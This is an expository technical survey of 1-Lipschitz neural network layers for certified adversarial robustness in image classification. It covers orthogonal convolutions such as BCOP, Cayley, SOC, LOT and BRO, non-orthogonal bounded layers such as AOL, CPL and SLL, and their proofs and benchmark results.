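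2. Because the set is closed and bounded, finitely many of these neighborhoods cover it. The minimum of the corresponding functions equals g at x and lies below g + ε everywhere.
3. Build such a minimum for each x. Near x, it lies above g − ε, so the maximum of finitely many of them is within ε of g everywhere.

MaxMin networks meet both conditions. A single linear layer can match two values at two points. Running two networks side by side, sorting their outputs and keeping the larger one gives the maximum of the two networks.

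The choice of norm also matters when running them side by side. The theorem requires each row of the first matrix to be a 1-Lipschitz function in the ℓp norm, and the absolute weights in each row of every later matrix to sum to at most 1. Stacking two matrices preserves both properties, because they concern each row separately, but it can violate a limit on the spectral norm. For example, two stacked copies of the 1 × 1 matrix (1) map x to (x, x), which is √2 times as long as x.

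The theorem therefore doesn't cover networks with orthogonal matrices, the kind that most ℓ2 certificates use. Anil and colleagues left that case open, although they found no 1-Lipschitz function that such networks failed to approximate in practice. They also noted that these networks are often easier to train. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, from 2025, proves a similar theorem for residual networks.

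The proof also does not bound the network's depth, because it may need arbitrarily many sorting steps. *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks* (2019) contrasts this with the classical theorem for unconstrained networks, which needs only two layers.

### Making a convolution orthogonal

Image classifiers rely on convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights, the kernel, at every position in an image. Each pixel is a vector with one number per channel, and a K × K kernel computes each output vector from a K × K patch of input vectors. A convolution is linear, so it corresponds to a matrix, but for a 32 × 32 image with 64 channels that matrix has 65,536 rows and as many columns, far too many for Björck's iteration.

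Arranging a kernel's weights as a matrix with one row per output channel, then orthogonalizing that matrix, does not make the convolution orthogonal, because the patches overlap. For example, the kernel (1/√2, 1/√2), applied to a one-dimensional signal with one channel, has a singular value of 1 when written as a one-row matrix. But the convolution turns the constant signal 1, 1, 1, … into √2, √2, √2, …, and the alternating signal 1, −1, 1, −1, … into zeros. Dividing the kernel by √2 makes the layer 1-Lipschitz, but the alternating signal still becomes zero. For a K × K kernel, orthogonalizing the matrix and dividing by K guarantees the same bound. This method, called reshaped kernel orthogonalization, still allows gradients to shrink.

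Li and colleagues instead build the kernel from pieces that preserve length. Their method, block convolution orthogonal parameterization (BCOP), uses projectors. A projector is a symmetric matrix P with P² = P. It keeps the part of a vector that lies in some subspace and removes the rest, while I − P keeps the part that P removes.

They use P to build a kernel that covers two neighboring pixels. The kernel leaves P's projection of each pixel's vector in place and moves the rest to the next pixel. For example, if P projects onto the first of two channels, channel 1 stays where it is and channel 2 shifts by one pixel. The convolution preserves the length of its input because the two parts that meet at each pixel are perpendicular.

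A K × K kernel combines K − 1 vertical pieces of this kind, K − 1 horizontal ones and an orthogonal matrix H that mixes the channels. Composing the pieces gives a single kernel, so the layer runs as an ordinary convolution. A 3 × 3 kernel needs H and four projectors. Each projector is RRᵀ, where R has orthonormal columns, and 20 rounds of Björck's iteration produce H and every R from unconstrained trainable matrices. Jaroslav Kautsky and Radka Turcajová proved in 1994 that the one-dimensional version of this construction yields every orthogonal kernel, and Lechao Xiao and colleagues extended it to two dimensions in 2018. The two-dimensional version cannot produce some orthogonal kernels. Li and colleagues found a 2 × 2 example that can be built only by putting the horizontal piece before the vertical one.

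The rest of the network must preserve gradients too. Li and colleagues removed batch normalization, which rescales activations, and skip connections, which can double the Lipschitz constant by adding a layer's input to its output. They replaced zero padding with cyclic padding, which fills the image border with values from the opposite edge. They reduced the resolution by rearranging each 2 × 2 block of pixels into four channels, without discarding values.

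### A disconnected set of kernels

Gradient descent changes weights in small steps, but the set of orthogonal convolutions consists of separate pieces. In the simplest case, with one channel and a two-weight kernel (a, b), orthogonality requires a² + b² = 1 and ab = 0, which leaves only (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). No continuous path through orthogonal kernels connects any two of these.

With more channels, the obstacle is the rank of each projector (the dimension of the subspace it keeps), which is a whole number and so cannot change gradually. Li and colleagues proved that one-dimensional orthogonal kernels of size K with n channels form 2(K − 1)n + 2 separate pieces, or 4 in the example above. For 2 × 2 kernels, there are at least 2(n + 1)² pieces, or 8,450 for 64 channels, and training cannot leave the piece in which it starts.

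Doubling the number of channels avoids this problem. If a projector on n channels has rank k, we can add n channels and a second projector, of rank n − k, that acts only on them. The combined projector has rank n out of 2n for any k, and the original channels behave as before. A layer with 2n channels in which every projector has rank n can therefore reproduce any BCOP layer with n channels, and training can move continuously among all of them. For this reason, BCOP fixes every projector's rank at half the number of channels. The doubled layer has four times as many parameters as the n-channel layer.

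### Training for a margin

The multi-class hinge loss has a target κ, which is set to √2 · Lε, the margin needed to certify an ℓ2 radius of ε. For each wrong class, the loss adds

max(0, κ − lead of the correct class over that class).

If κ is 0.71 and the correct class scores 0.4 and 0.9 higher than the two other classes, the loss is 0.31. Once both differences are at least κ, the loss is zero and the example no longer affects the weights. Anil and colleagues found this loss more effective than Lipschitz-margin training.

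Li and colleagues set L = 1 and used margin targets of 0.7071 for CIFAR-10 and 2.12 for MNIST, which correspond to radii of 0.5 and 1.5. The CIFAR-10 target is well above the margin required at the test radius of 36/255. The MNIST target is slightly below the 2.23 required at the test radius of 1.58, so an image that only just reaches the target fails the test.

The table compares BCOP with spectral normalization on two architectures, a small one with two convolutional and two linear layers and a large one with four convolutional and three linear layers. It also includes a fully connected network of the kind Anil and colleagues proposed and the networks that Wong and colleagues trained on the robust loss. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

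| Network | MNIST, ℓ2 radius 1.58 | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 radius 36/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalization, small | 96.86 / 42.95 | 62.18 / 48.03 |
| BCOP, small | 97.54 / 45.84 | 64.53 / 50.01 |
| Spectral normalization, large | 98.31 / 53.77 | 67.51 / 53.64 |
| BCOP, large | 98.69 / 56.37 | 72.16 / 58.26 |
| Fully connected, MaxMin | 98.71 / 54.46 | 62.60 / 49.97 |
| Wong and colleagues, large | 88.12 / 44.53 | 59.76 / 50.60 |
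| Wong and colleagues, ResNet | – | 61.20 / 51.96 |

On CIFAR-10, the large BCOP network beats the ResNet of Wong and colleagues by about 6 points of certified accuracy and 11 points of clean accuracy. It also beats spectral normalization in certified accuracy, by 2 points with the small architecture and 4.6 with the large one. The gap would be expected to widen in the larger network if spectral normalization shrinks gradients at every layer. In one of the large network's layers, many singular values fell to zero during training under spectral normalization and the reshaped kernel method, while BCOP's stayed at 1. Convolutions add little on MNIST, where the fully connected network comes within two points of the convolutional ones.

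The fully connected result is also a better guide than the robustness experiment of Anil and colleagues, who trained MNIST networks for ℓ∞ certificates. Their paper gives the margin needed for radius ε as Lε/2 in one place and Lε in another, but the ℓ∞ margin rule requires 2Lε.

Under a projected gradient attack, the large BCOP network keeps 64.12% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about 6 points above its certified accuracy. On MNIST it keeps 86.38%, 30 points above its certified accuracy, so its true robust accuracy at that radius remains very uncertain.

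Attacks and certificates can rank networks differently, as another design shows. Haifeng Qian and Mark Wegman had also built 1-Lipschitz networks, but without preserving gradients. On CIFAR-10, one of them reaches 79.15% clean accuracy and 72.07% under the same attack, both well above BCOP, but only 44.46% certified accuracy. Part of the difference arises because it uses a separate network for each class, which raises the factor in the margin rule from √2 to 2.

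### Measuring expressiveness with the Wasserstein distance

Classification accuracy depends on the data and the loss as well as on the architecture. For a more direct test of how much a constrained network can express, both teams estimated Wasserstein distances. The Wasserstein distance between two probability distributions is the least average distance over which probability must move to turn one into the other. It also equals the largest possible value of

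(average of f over one distribution) − (average of f over the other)

among all 1-Lipschitz functions f. Every 1-Lipschitz network therefore gives a lower bound, up to sampling error, and a more expressive architecture can give a higher one. The best f has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, so the test is especially hard on networks that shrink gradients.

Anil and colleagues first chose pairs of distributions whose distance is exactly 1 and whose best f is a cone. In 512 dimensions, seven-layer networks reached 0.49 with ReLU and 0.88 with MaxMin, while networks that sorted whole layers reached 1.00. Both teams then compared real images with images from a trained generator, where the true distance is unknown.

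| Weight constraint | ReLU | MaxMin |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected: spectral normalization | 0.95 | 1.36 |
| MNIST, fully connected: Björck | 1.40 | 2.16 |
| STL-10 photographs, convolutional: spectral normalization | 7.06 | 7.39 |
| STL-10 photographs, convolutional: reshaped kernel | 7.82 | 8.95 |
| STL-10 photographs, convolutional: BCOP | 8.28 | 9.91 |

Orthogonal weights and sorting activations each raise the estimate, and combining them gives the highest value in both experiments. MaxMin adds only 0.33 to the STL-10 estimate under spectral normalization but 1.63 under BCOP, because an activation that preserves gradients helps little when the weights shrink them.

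### Costs and successors

One training step of the large CIFAR-10 network took 0.138 seconds with BCOP and 0.041 seconds without any constraint. At the BCOP rate, the full 200 epochs take about three hours on one GPU. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions*, add that small errors in the projectors carry over into the final kernel, and that BCOP provides no bound on the resulting error.

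Their own layer, SOC, starts from a convolution whose matrix equals minus its transpose. The exponential of such a matrix is always orthogonal, and a short power series approximates it with a provable error bound. In a 20-layer CIFAR-10 network, SOC improved on BCOP by 2.82 points of clean accuracy and 3.91 points of certified accuracy, and training took 54.6% less time. With 30 or more layers, both accuracies were at least 10 points higher than BCOP's. The Cayley layer, from the same year, also avoids projectors, by orthogonalizing the convolution one frequency at a time.

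## Orthogonal convolutions in the frequency domain: Trockman and Kolter, 2021

BCOP builds each orthogonal kernel from projectors whose rank stays fixed during training, and it cannot produce some orthogonal kernels. In *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, Trockman and Kolter (2021) instead used the Cayley transform, a single smooth formula that Arthur Cayley published in 1846, to turn an unconstrained kernel into an orthogonal convolution. The weights of this convolution may extend over the whole image.

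### The Cayley transform

A matrix A is skew-symmetric if Aᵀ = −A. Any square matrix B yields one, B − Bᵀ, so training can adjust B freely. The Cayley transform then computes

Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

The inverse of I + A always exists. If it didn't, some nonzero vector v would satisfy Av = −v, and vᵀAv would equal −‖v‖². But vᵀAv is a number, so it equals its own transpose, vᵀAᵀv, which is −vᵀAv because A is skew-symmetric. So vᵀAv must be zero, which means ‖v‖² is zero and v can't be nonzero.

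To see that Q is orthogonal, note that transposing I + A gives I − A and vice versa. Therefore

QᵀQ = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A)(I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

The two middle factors commute, because their product is I − A² in either order. Swapping them puts each factor next to its own inverse, so the whole product is I.

In the 2 × 2 case, A has zeros on the diagonal and the entries a and −a off it. Multiplying out gives a matrix Q with rows (cos θ, −sin θ) and (sin θ, cos θ), where

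cos θ = (1 − a²)/(1 + a²) and sin θ = 2a/(1 + a²).

This is a rotation by θ = 2·arctan(a). The angle is 90 degrees when a = 1 and about 169 degrees when a = 10, but it is not 180 degrees for any finite a.

The Cayley transform cannot produce a matrix with the eigenvalue −1. This excludes rotations by 180 degrees, which reverse every vector, and reflections, which reverse some direction. If Qv = −v and v = (I + A)w, then (I − A)w = −(I + A)w, which simplifies to 2w = 0, so v must be zero. Multiplying Q by a diagonal matrix of 1s and −1s can produce the missing matrices, but gradient descent cannot optimize these discrete signs. Trockman and Kolter tried random sign matrices and saw no improvement.

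### One small matrix per frequency

The full matrix of a convolution is far too large to invert at every training step. Trockman and Kolter avoid inverting it by using the Fourier transform, which represents an n × n image as a sum of n² waves. They use circular convolution, with the same cyclic padding as in BCOP. Such a convolution treats all positions alike and never turns one wave into another. With a single channel, it only multiplies each wave by a complex number. The number's absolute value gives the change in the wave's strength, and its angle gives the shift. In an orthogonal convolution, all these numbers have absolute value 1.

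With c channels, each wave has c coefficients, and the convolution multiplies them by a c × c matrix of complex numbers. Because the Fourier transform preserves length when suitably scaled, the convolution is orthogonal exactly when all n² small matrices are unitary, the complex counterpart of orthogonal. For a 32 × 32 image with 64 channels, there are 1,024 matrices of size 64 × 64, and inverting them takes about a million times fewer operations than inverting the full matrix would.

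The Cayley transform can be worked out by hand on a ring of four pixels with one channel. Let A compute half of the right neighbor minus half of the left neighbor. A multiplies the four waves by 0, i, 0 and −i. The Cayley transform maps each value λ to (1 − λ)/(1 + λ), which gives 1, −i, 1 and i, all of absolute value 1. In pixel space, the new kernel gives weight ½ each to the pixel itself, its left neighbor and the opposite pixel, and −½ to its right neighbor.

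The new kernel covers the whole ring, although A involves only immediate neighbors. Varying the ½ in A changes the kernel smoothly, so training can move through a continuous range of orthogonal convolutions. The set of orthogonal kernels of a fixed size is disconnected. The Cayley layer avoids this problem but gives up control over the size of the final kernel.

### The algorithm and its limits

For equal numbers of input and output channels, the layer works as follows:

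1. Pad the trainable kernel with zeros to the size of the image, and take the Fourier transforms of the kernel and the input.
2. At each frequency, take the kernel's c × c matrix W and compute A = W − W*, where the star means transposing the matrix and conjugating its entries.
3. Solve (I + A)y = x for y, where x holds the input's coefficients at that frequency.
4. Compute y − Ay, which equals (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹x.
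5. Apply the inverse Fourier transform.

The output is real even though the arithmetic is complex, because the Fourier transform only changes the coordinates of a real calculation. If the numbers of input and output channels differ, the method in effect pads the matrix with zeros to make it square and then drops the extra columns or rows.

The inverses take most of the computation, which grows as n²c³. The computation for BCOP's orthogonalization grows only as c³ because it doesn't involve the image, but the inverses in Cayley layers can run in parallel, and larger kernels need no extra computation. On the large CIFAR-10 network of Li and colleagues, an epoch took 9 seconds with Cayley layers and 21 with BCOP. On a wide residual network with larger feature maps, Cayley layers were slower, taking 211 seconds compared with 109 for BCOP and about 46 for ordinary layers.

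Circular padding makes opposite edges of a photograph neighbors, though Trockman and Kolter expected little harm when the subject is near the center. The layer also doesn't support stride directly, because a convolution with stride 2 discards values by skipping every other position and so can't be inverted. The Cayley network instead rearranges pixels into channels, as BCOP networks do.

Rounding errors were harmless. In 32-bit arithmetic, the ratio of output length to input length stayed between 0.99999 and 1.00001 before and after training.

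### A narrow lead over simpler layers

Trockman and Kolter trained the large network of Li and colleagues with MaxMin activations and a hinge loss aimed at a radius of 0.5. The table gives averages over five runs on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. AutoAttack is a standard collection of strong attacks.

| Layer | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 75.33% | 65.13% | 59.16% |
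| Cayley, Lipschitz bound 0.85 | 74.35% | 65.00% | 59.99% |
| BCOP | 75.11% | 64.62% | 58.29% |
| Reshaped kernel, Björck | 74.47% | 66.10% | 57.50% |
| Reshaped kernel, Cayley | 73.92% | 65.95% | 57.48% |

The Cayley layer beats BCOP by 0.87 points of certified accuracy and 0.22 points of clean accuracy. The training recipe made a larger difference to clean accuracy. With the same architecture, the BCOP network of Li and colleagues scored about three points lower in clean accuracy and almost the same in certified accuracy.

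The reshaped kernel methods, which let gradients shrink, certify fewer images than the Cayley layer but withstand attacks slightly better. A search near the data found a steepest slope of 0.667 for the Björck version and 0.740 for the Cayley layer. The margin rule assumes a slope of 1 for both, so it underestimates the robustness of the reshaped kernel network more.

Lowering the Cayley network's Lipschitz bound to 0.85 raised its certified accuracy to 59.99%. Scaling a trained network's outputs leaves its certified radii unchanged, so the gain must come from training. If the hinge loss's target margin stays the same, a network with a lower bound must have a larger certified radius to reach it.

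Trockman and Kolter were surprised by how similar the four best methods were after such rescaling. They conjectured that control over the Lipschitz constant, rather than orthogonality, matters most for the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The full advantage of orthogonality might appear only in deeper networks.

The Cayley layer's extra expressiveness does show in the Wasserstein experiment of Li and colleagues on STL-10 photographs, where steeper slopes directly raise the estimate. The Cayley layer reached 10.72, compared with 10.08 for BCOP's best run, 9.18 for reshaped kernels and 7.50 for spectral normalization. Classification at a small radius apparently doesn't need much of this expressiveness.

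Enlarging the Cayley network improved certified accuracy only up to a point. Tripling the width and enlarging the kernels to 5 × 5 raised it to 61.13%. (For BCOP at this width, the paper's text gives 60.55% and its table 59.69%.) At eight times the original width, certified accuracy was slightly lower, at 61.03%, and an epoch took 260 seconds instead of 32. Residual networks did not improve certified accuracy either.

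### Other maps to orthogonal weights

SOC, the layer of Singla and Feizi, replaces the Cayley transform with the matrix exponential. In the 2 × 2 case, the exponential rotates by the angle a itself and so reaches 180 degrees. Reflections remain impossible, because the exponential of a real skew-symmetric matrix always has determinant +1. The layer never forms the exponential explicitly. It applies the skew-symmetric kernel to the input again and again and adds up the terms of the series

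x + Ax + A²x/2! + A³x/3! + …

Stopping after t terms leaves an error of at most ‖A‖ᵗ/t!, where ‖A‖ is the spectral norm. Singla and Feizi use 6 terms in training and 12 in evaluation. The largest norm they measured was 1.8, so with 12 terms the error is at most 0.0000024 per layer, which can loosen the Lipschitz bound of a 40-layer network by only about 0.01%. With 6 terms the error is at most 0.047 per layer, which can loosen the same bound about sixfold. A valid certificate therefore requires the longer series, which slows evaluation.

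Their experiments bear on the conjecture about depth. In networks with 5 layers, BCOP certified 58.01% of CIFAR-10 images and SOC 59.16%. With 40 layers, BCOP fell to 38.87% and SOC only to 54.36%. Both layers are orthogonal, so orthogonality alone doesn't make a deep network trainable. The map from free parameters to weights matters too. (The gains of 2.82 and 3.91 points that Singla and Feizi's introduction gives for 20 layers are those of the 15-layer network in their results. At 20 layers, SOC gained 6.59 points of clean accuracy and 9.82 points of certified accuracy.)

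Xu, Li and Li (2022), in *LOT*, start from an unconstrained matrix V and compute its polar factor, (VVᵀ)^(−1/2)V, at each frequency. If V is already orthogonal, the formula returns it unchanged, so LOT can represent every orthogonal kernel, including reflections. Rescaling V doesn't change the result, whereas in SOC, shrinking the weights, as weight decay and other common training practices do, pulls the layer toward the identity. LOT also pads the image with zeros before the Fourier transform and crops the result, so that opposite edges no longer mix. Cropping can reduce the output's norm but not increase it, so the certificate stays valid. With 40 layers, LOT certified 63.50% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 59.04% for the best earlier method.

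LOT's weak point is the inverse square root, which it computes with Newton's iteration. This takes a lot of time and memory in training and can become unstable in 32-bit arithmetic. Xu and colleagues therefore start most layers at the identity and switch to 64-bit precision for the final weights. The higher precision may not be enough, since Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* that an ordinary random initialization still produced a layer that was not orthogonal.

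The Cholesky method needs no iteration. It factors VVᵀ into LLᵀ, where L is lower triangular, and uses L⁻¹V as the weights. Multiplying these weights by their transpose gives L⁻¹LLᵀ(L⁻¹)ᵀ = I, so the rows are orthonormal. In practice, the method adds a small constant to the diagonal of VVᵀ so that the factorization cannot fail. This makes the singular values slightly less than 1, so the layer's Lipschitz constant stays at most 1 and the certificate remains valid.

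Lai and colleagues' own layer, BRO, uses a block reflector,

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

where V has fewer columns than rows. The matrix P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ is the projector onto the space that the columns of V span. Since P² = P, squaring I − 2P gives I − 4P + 4P = I, and because W is symmetric, this makes it orthogonal. It reverses every vector in that space and leaves perpendicular vectors alone, so its only eigenvalues are 1 and −1. In two dimensions, a single column gives a reflection and two independent columns give the rotation by 180 degrees. These are exactly the matrices that the Cayley transform misses, and BRO can produce no others. Lai and colleagues accept this restriction and rely on stacking many layers.

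In the table, n is the image's side length, c the number of channels, t the number of terms or iterations, and r the number of columns of V in BRO. The table gives the computation needed to build the weights, except for SOC, where it gives the computation needed to run the series on the input. The last row is a 2025 method that returns to explicit kernels.

| Layer | Formula | Cost | Exactness |
|---|---|---|---|
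| Cayley | (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ | n²c³ | exact up to rounding |
| SOC | exp(A) | t convolutions instead of one | error at most ‖A‖ᵗ/t! |
| LOT | (VVᵀ)^(−1/2)V | about 4tn²c³ | approximate, can fail for some V |
| Cholesky | L⁻¹V with LLᵀ = VVᵀ | c³ for a dense layer | exact up to the added constant |
| BRO | I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ | n²c²r | exact up to rounding |
| Adaptive orthogonal convolution | BCOP kernel fused with a reshaped kernel | independent of image and batch size | exact if the inner matrices are orthogonal |

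To compare the layers fairly, Lai and colleagues put each one into the same CIFAR-10 architecture, with the same loss and the same four million additional generated images. Because memory was limited, they used fewer layers for the methods that needed more of it.

| Layer | Number of convolutions | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy, 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOT | 2 | 85.7% | 76.4% |
| Cholesky | 6 | 85.4% | 76.6% |
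| Cayley | 6 | 86.7% | 77.7% |
| SOC | 12 | 86.6% | 78.2% |
| BRO | 12 | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| Ordinary, with a Lipschitz penalty | 12 | 86.7% | 78.1% |

All the certified accuracies lie within two points of each other, and the methods with fewer layers tend to do worse. The network in the last row has no orthogonal convolutions. Its training only estimates each convolution's Lipschitz constant and penalizes large values, yet it comes within 0.2 points of the best network. This supports Trockman and Kolter's conjecture in networks much stronger than theirs.

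### Overhead at ImageNet scale

Frequency-domain layers need a lot of computation on ImageNet photographs, because the number of matrices grows with the number of pixels. Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2025), in *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures*, therefore returned to BCOP, which constructs its kernel with the same amount of computation for any image size, and added native stride. When the stride equals the kernel size, patches don't overlap, and orthogonalizing the reshaped kernel gives an exactly orthogonal convolution. Adaptive orthogonal convolution (AOC) fuses such a kernel with a BCOP kernel to obtain any kernel size at least as large as the stride.

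Native stride avoids a lot of computation. Rearranging pixels to get a stride of 2 multiplies the input channels by four, and because the computation needed for orthogonalization can grow with the cube of the number of channels, it can increase by a factor of up to 64. AOC also fuses BCOP's many small pieces in parallel rather than sequentially. The result is an ordinary kernel, so AOC supports grouped, dilated and transposed convolutions.

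Trockman and Kolter timed a ResNet-34 on 224 × 224 images. Each figure is the time per training step relative to that of the same network with ordinary convolutions.

| Layer | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 | Batch of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOC | 1.75 | 1.25 | 1.13 |
| BCOP, original code | 2.85 | 2.20 | 2.03 |
| Cayley | 4.27 | – | – |
| SOC | 4.86 | – | – |

Building AOC's kernels adds between 70 and 102 milliseconds to a step at every batch size, so the relative overhead falls as batches grow. At test time, the AOC network is 2 to 6% slower than the ordinary one, while SOC takes more than eight times as long.

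The faster code also made it practical to train an old design at a larger size. An AOC network with 41.3 million parameters certified 64.3% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 36/255, compared with 58.2% for the original BCOP network with 2.6 million. AOC is no more expressive than the BCOP kernels inside it, so some of the progress credited to newer layers may come from larger networks and longer training. On ImageNet, AOC reached 42.1% clean accuracy and 26.3% certified accuracy at the same radius, well below the 35.0% certified accuracy that a non-orthogonal network had already reached.

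The same group collected AOC and improved versions of several other layers in a software library. *Orthogonium* (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2025) reports a slowdown of about 10% at ImageNet scale. It also gives a slowdown factor of at most 1.13 for a batch size of 256, but the timings in the AOC paper reach 1.13 only at 512.

The library's tests, which measure each layer's singular values, exposed an error in published work. The original version of the Householder activation, an alternative to MaxMin, lacked a factor of 1/√2, so its Lipschitz constant was √2 instead of 1. Across ten layers, that could make the true constant 32 times the assumed one. Boissin and colleagues also say that the proofs for SOC assume circular padding while its code pads with zeros, but Singla and Feizi's proof that their kernels are skew-symmetric assumes zero padding.

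## Layers bounded by 1 without being orthogonal

In the comparison by Lai and colleagues, a network of ordinary convolutions with a penalty on their Lipschitz constants came within 0.2 points of the best orthogonal network. The margin rule only requires each layer's Lipschitz constant to be at most 1, and several constructions guarantee this without making the layer orthogonal. Most of them need less computation than the Cayley transform, and they allow weights that orthogonal layers exclude.

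### Rescaling the columns

In *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, Prach and Lampert (2022) start from an unconstrained matrix W and rescale its columns. Let M = WᵀW, whose entry Mᵢⱼ is the inner product of columns i and j, and let sᵢ be the sum of the absolute values in row i of M. The almost-orthogonal Lipschitz layer (AOL) divides column i of W by √sᵢ.

To see that the result has a spectral norm of at most 1, take any vector v of length 1 and let uᵢ = vᵢ/√sᵢ. The rescaled matrix maps v to Wu, whose squared length is the sum of Mᵢⱼuᵢuⱼ over all i and j. Since 2|uᵢuⱼ| is at most uᵢ² + uⱼ² and M is symmetric,

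Σ Mᵢⱼuᵢuⱼ ≤ Σ ½|Mᵢⱼ|(uᵢ² + uⱼ²) = Σ sᵢuᵢ² = Σ vᵢ² = 1.

If the columns of W are perpendicular, M is diagonal, and the rescaling only sets each column's length to 1. Otherwise the layer shrinks some directions. For example, let W have the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). Then M has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), and its row sums are 2 and 3. Dividing the columns of W by √2 and √3 gives a matrix with singular values 1 and about 0.41, so the layer is 1-Lipschitz but shrinks one direction by more than half. Dividing W by its spectral norm instead would give singular values 1 and about 0.38.

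The bound is exact here, but it can be loose in other cases. Three columns of length 1, set 120 degrees apart in a plane, have pairwise inner products of −½, so every sum is 2. After rescaling, the largest singular value is only 0.87.

Training reduces this waste because overlapping columns increase the sums, which narrows the range of the layer's outputs and makes large margins harder to reach. Prach and Lampert found that in a trained convolution, the matrix corresponding to M had diagonal entries mostly close to 1 and other entries close to 0. They started training from identity maps or perpendicular columns, where the bound is exact.

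For a convolution, the sums come from convolving the kernel with itself. There is one factor per input channel, and the amount of computation doesn't depend on the image size. With one channel and a two-weight kernel (a, b), the layer divides both weights by |a| + |b|. It therefore leaves the kernel (1 − t, t) unchanged for every t from 0 to 1, so training can move smoothly from (1, 0) to (0, 1). No path through orthogonal kernels connects these two, and the kernels between them on this path shrink some signals.

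### An offset and a temperature

Prach and Lampert trained their networks with a variant of the loss from Lipschitz-margin training. It subtracts an offset u from the correct class's score, divides all scores by a temperature t, computes the cross-entropy and multiplies the result by t. With two classes and a lead of m for the correct class, the loss is

t · ln(1 + e^((u − m)/t)).

The offset u sets the lead that training aims for, and u = √2 corresponds to a certified radius of 1. The temperature t determines how sharply the loss levels off near that lead. As t approaches zero, the loss approaches the hinge loss max(0, u − m). With u = √2 and t = ¼, a small increase in the lead m lowers the loss by 97% of that increase at m = 0.5, by 50% at m = √2 and by 9% at m = 2. Examples whose lead is already well above u therefore have little influence on the weights.

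Changing u and t together trades clean accuracy for certified accuracy at large radii. The table shows results for a small AOL network on CIFAR-10, with t kept proportional to u.

| Radius that u corresponds to | Clean accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 108/255 | Certified, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 79.8% | 45.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| 1/4 | 77.4% | 63.0% | 33.0% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 70.4% | 62.6% | 47.9% | 22.2% |
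| 4 | 59.8% | 55.5% | 46.5% | 30.8% |
| 16 | 48.2% | 45.2% | 39.4% | 28.6% |

The best offset is larger than the test radius alone requires. At a radius of 36/255 (0.14), a target of ¼ does best, and at radius 1, a target of 4 does best. If the target is far beyond any lead the network can reach, almost every example keeps its full influence, so training raises the average lead instead of the number of images that pass the test.

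The loss also accounts for much of AOL's advantage over earlier methods. The largest AOL network certified 49.0% of images at 108/255, compared with 35.5% for an improved SOC network, but its clean accuracy was lower (71.6% against 76.4%). The small AOL network with a target of ¼ scored close to the SOC network on both measures.

### A gradient step on a convex function

The convex potential layer (CPL) comes from Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*. A residual layer adds a correction to its input, which resembles one short step along a path x(t). Suppose the path follows

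dx/dt = −∇f(x) + Ax,

where f is convex and A is skew-symmetric. Two such paths never move apart. The term Ax on its own preserves distances. Solving its equation exactly gives the matrix exponential used in SOC, and a midpoint approximation gives the Cayley transform. CPL uses the other term, the gradient of a convex function.

Let σ be an activation such as ReLU that never decreases and is 1-Lipschitz. Then Wσ(Wᵀx + b) is the gradient of a convex function, and the layer computes

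x − (2/‖W‖²) Wσ(Wᵀx + b),

where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm. For the proof, take two inputs that differ by d, and let e be the resulting difference in the activations. Each eᵢ equals (Wᵀd)ᵢ times a number between 0 and 1, so eᵢ² ≤ eᵢ(Wᵀd)ᵢ. Summing over the neurons gives ‖e‖² ≤ e·Wᵀd. With a step size of h, the outputs differ by d − hWe, and

‖d − hWe‖² = ‖d‖² − 2h(e·Wᵀd) + h²‖We‖² ≤ ‖d‖² − h(2 − h‖W‖²)‖e‖².

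The last term cannot increase the distance as long as h is at most 2/‖W‖², the value that CPL uses.

With a single input, W = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes x − 2ReLU(x), which is −|x|. Its slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at 0, although the activation is ReLU.

Unlike AOL, CPL needs the spectral norm itself. Meunier and colleagues estimate it with power iteration, which multiplies a vector by W and Wᵀ in turn until the vector settles on the direction that W stretches most. One round per training step is enough because the weights change slowly. Before certifying, Meunier and colleagues run 100 rounds. Brau and colleagues point out that the estimate approaches the true norm from below, so stopping too early makes the certified radii too large.

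Networks of these layers trained stably with up to 1,000 layers and no batch normalization, though such depth did not improve accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the largest CPL network in the main comparison reached 78.5% clean accuracy and 64.4% certified accuracy at 36/255, compared with 78.0% and 62.7% for a 20-layer SOC network. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, SOC's certified accuracy was one point higher. CPL did better under attack, and at a radius of 0.8 on CIFAR-10 the smallest CPL network was more than ten points more accurate than a 10-layer SOC network. Meunier and colleagues suggest that CPL's true Lipschitz constant is well below 1, which would make the network more robust than its certificates guarantee.

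### One inequality for both

In 2023, Alexandre Araujo and colleagues joined the two ideas in the SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL), named after semidefinite programming. The common condition is

WᵀW ⪯ T,

where T is a diagonal matrix with positive entries tᵢ. The symbol ⪯ means that vᵀWᵀWv ≤ vᵀTv for every vector v. Any T that satisfies this condition yields two 1-Lipschitz layers. One is linear and divides column i of W by √tᵢ. The other is residual and computes

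x − 2WT⁻¹σ(Wᵀx + b).

The proof for CPL carries over once each neuron's inequality is divided by tᵢ. The outputs now differ by d − 2WT⁻¹e, whose squared length is

‖d‖² − 4eᵀT⁻¹Wᵀd + 4‖WT⁻¹e‖².

The middle term subtracts at least 4eᵀT⁻¹e, and by the condition on T, the last term adds at most the same amount.

| Choice of T | Linear layer | Residual layer |
|---|---|---|
| ‖W‖² for every neuron | spectral normalization | CPL |
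| Absolute row sums of WᵀW | AOL | SLL |

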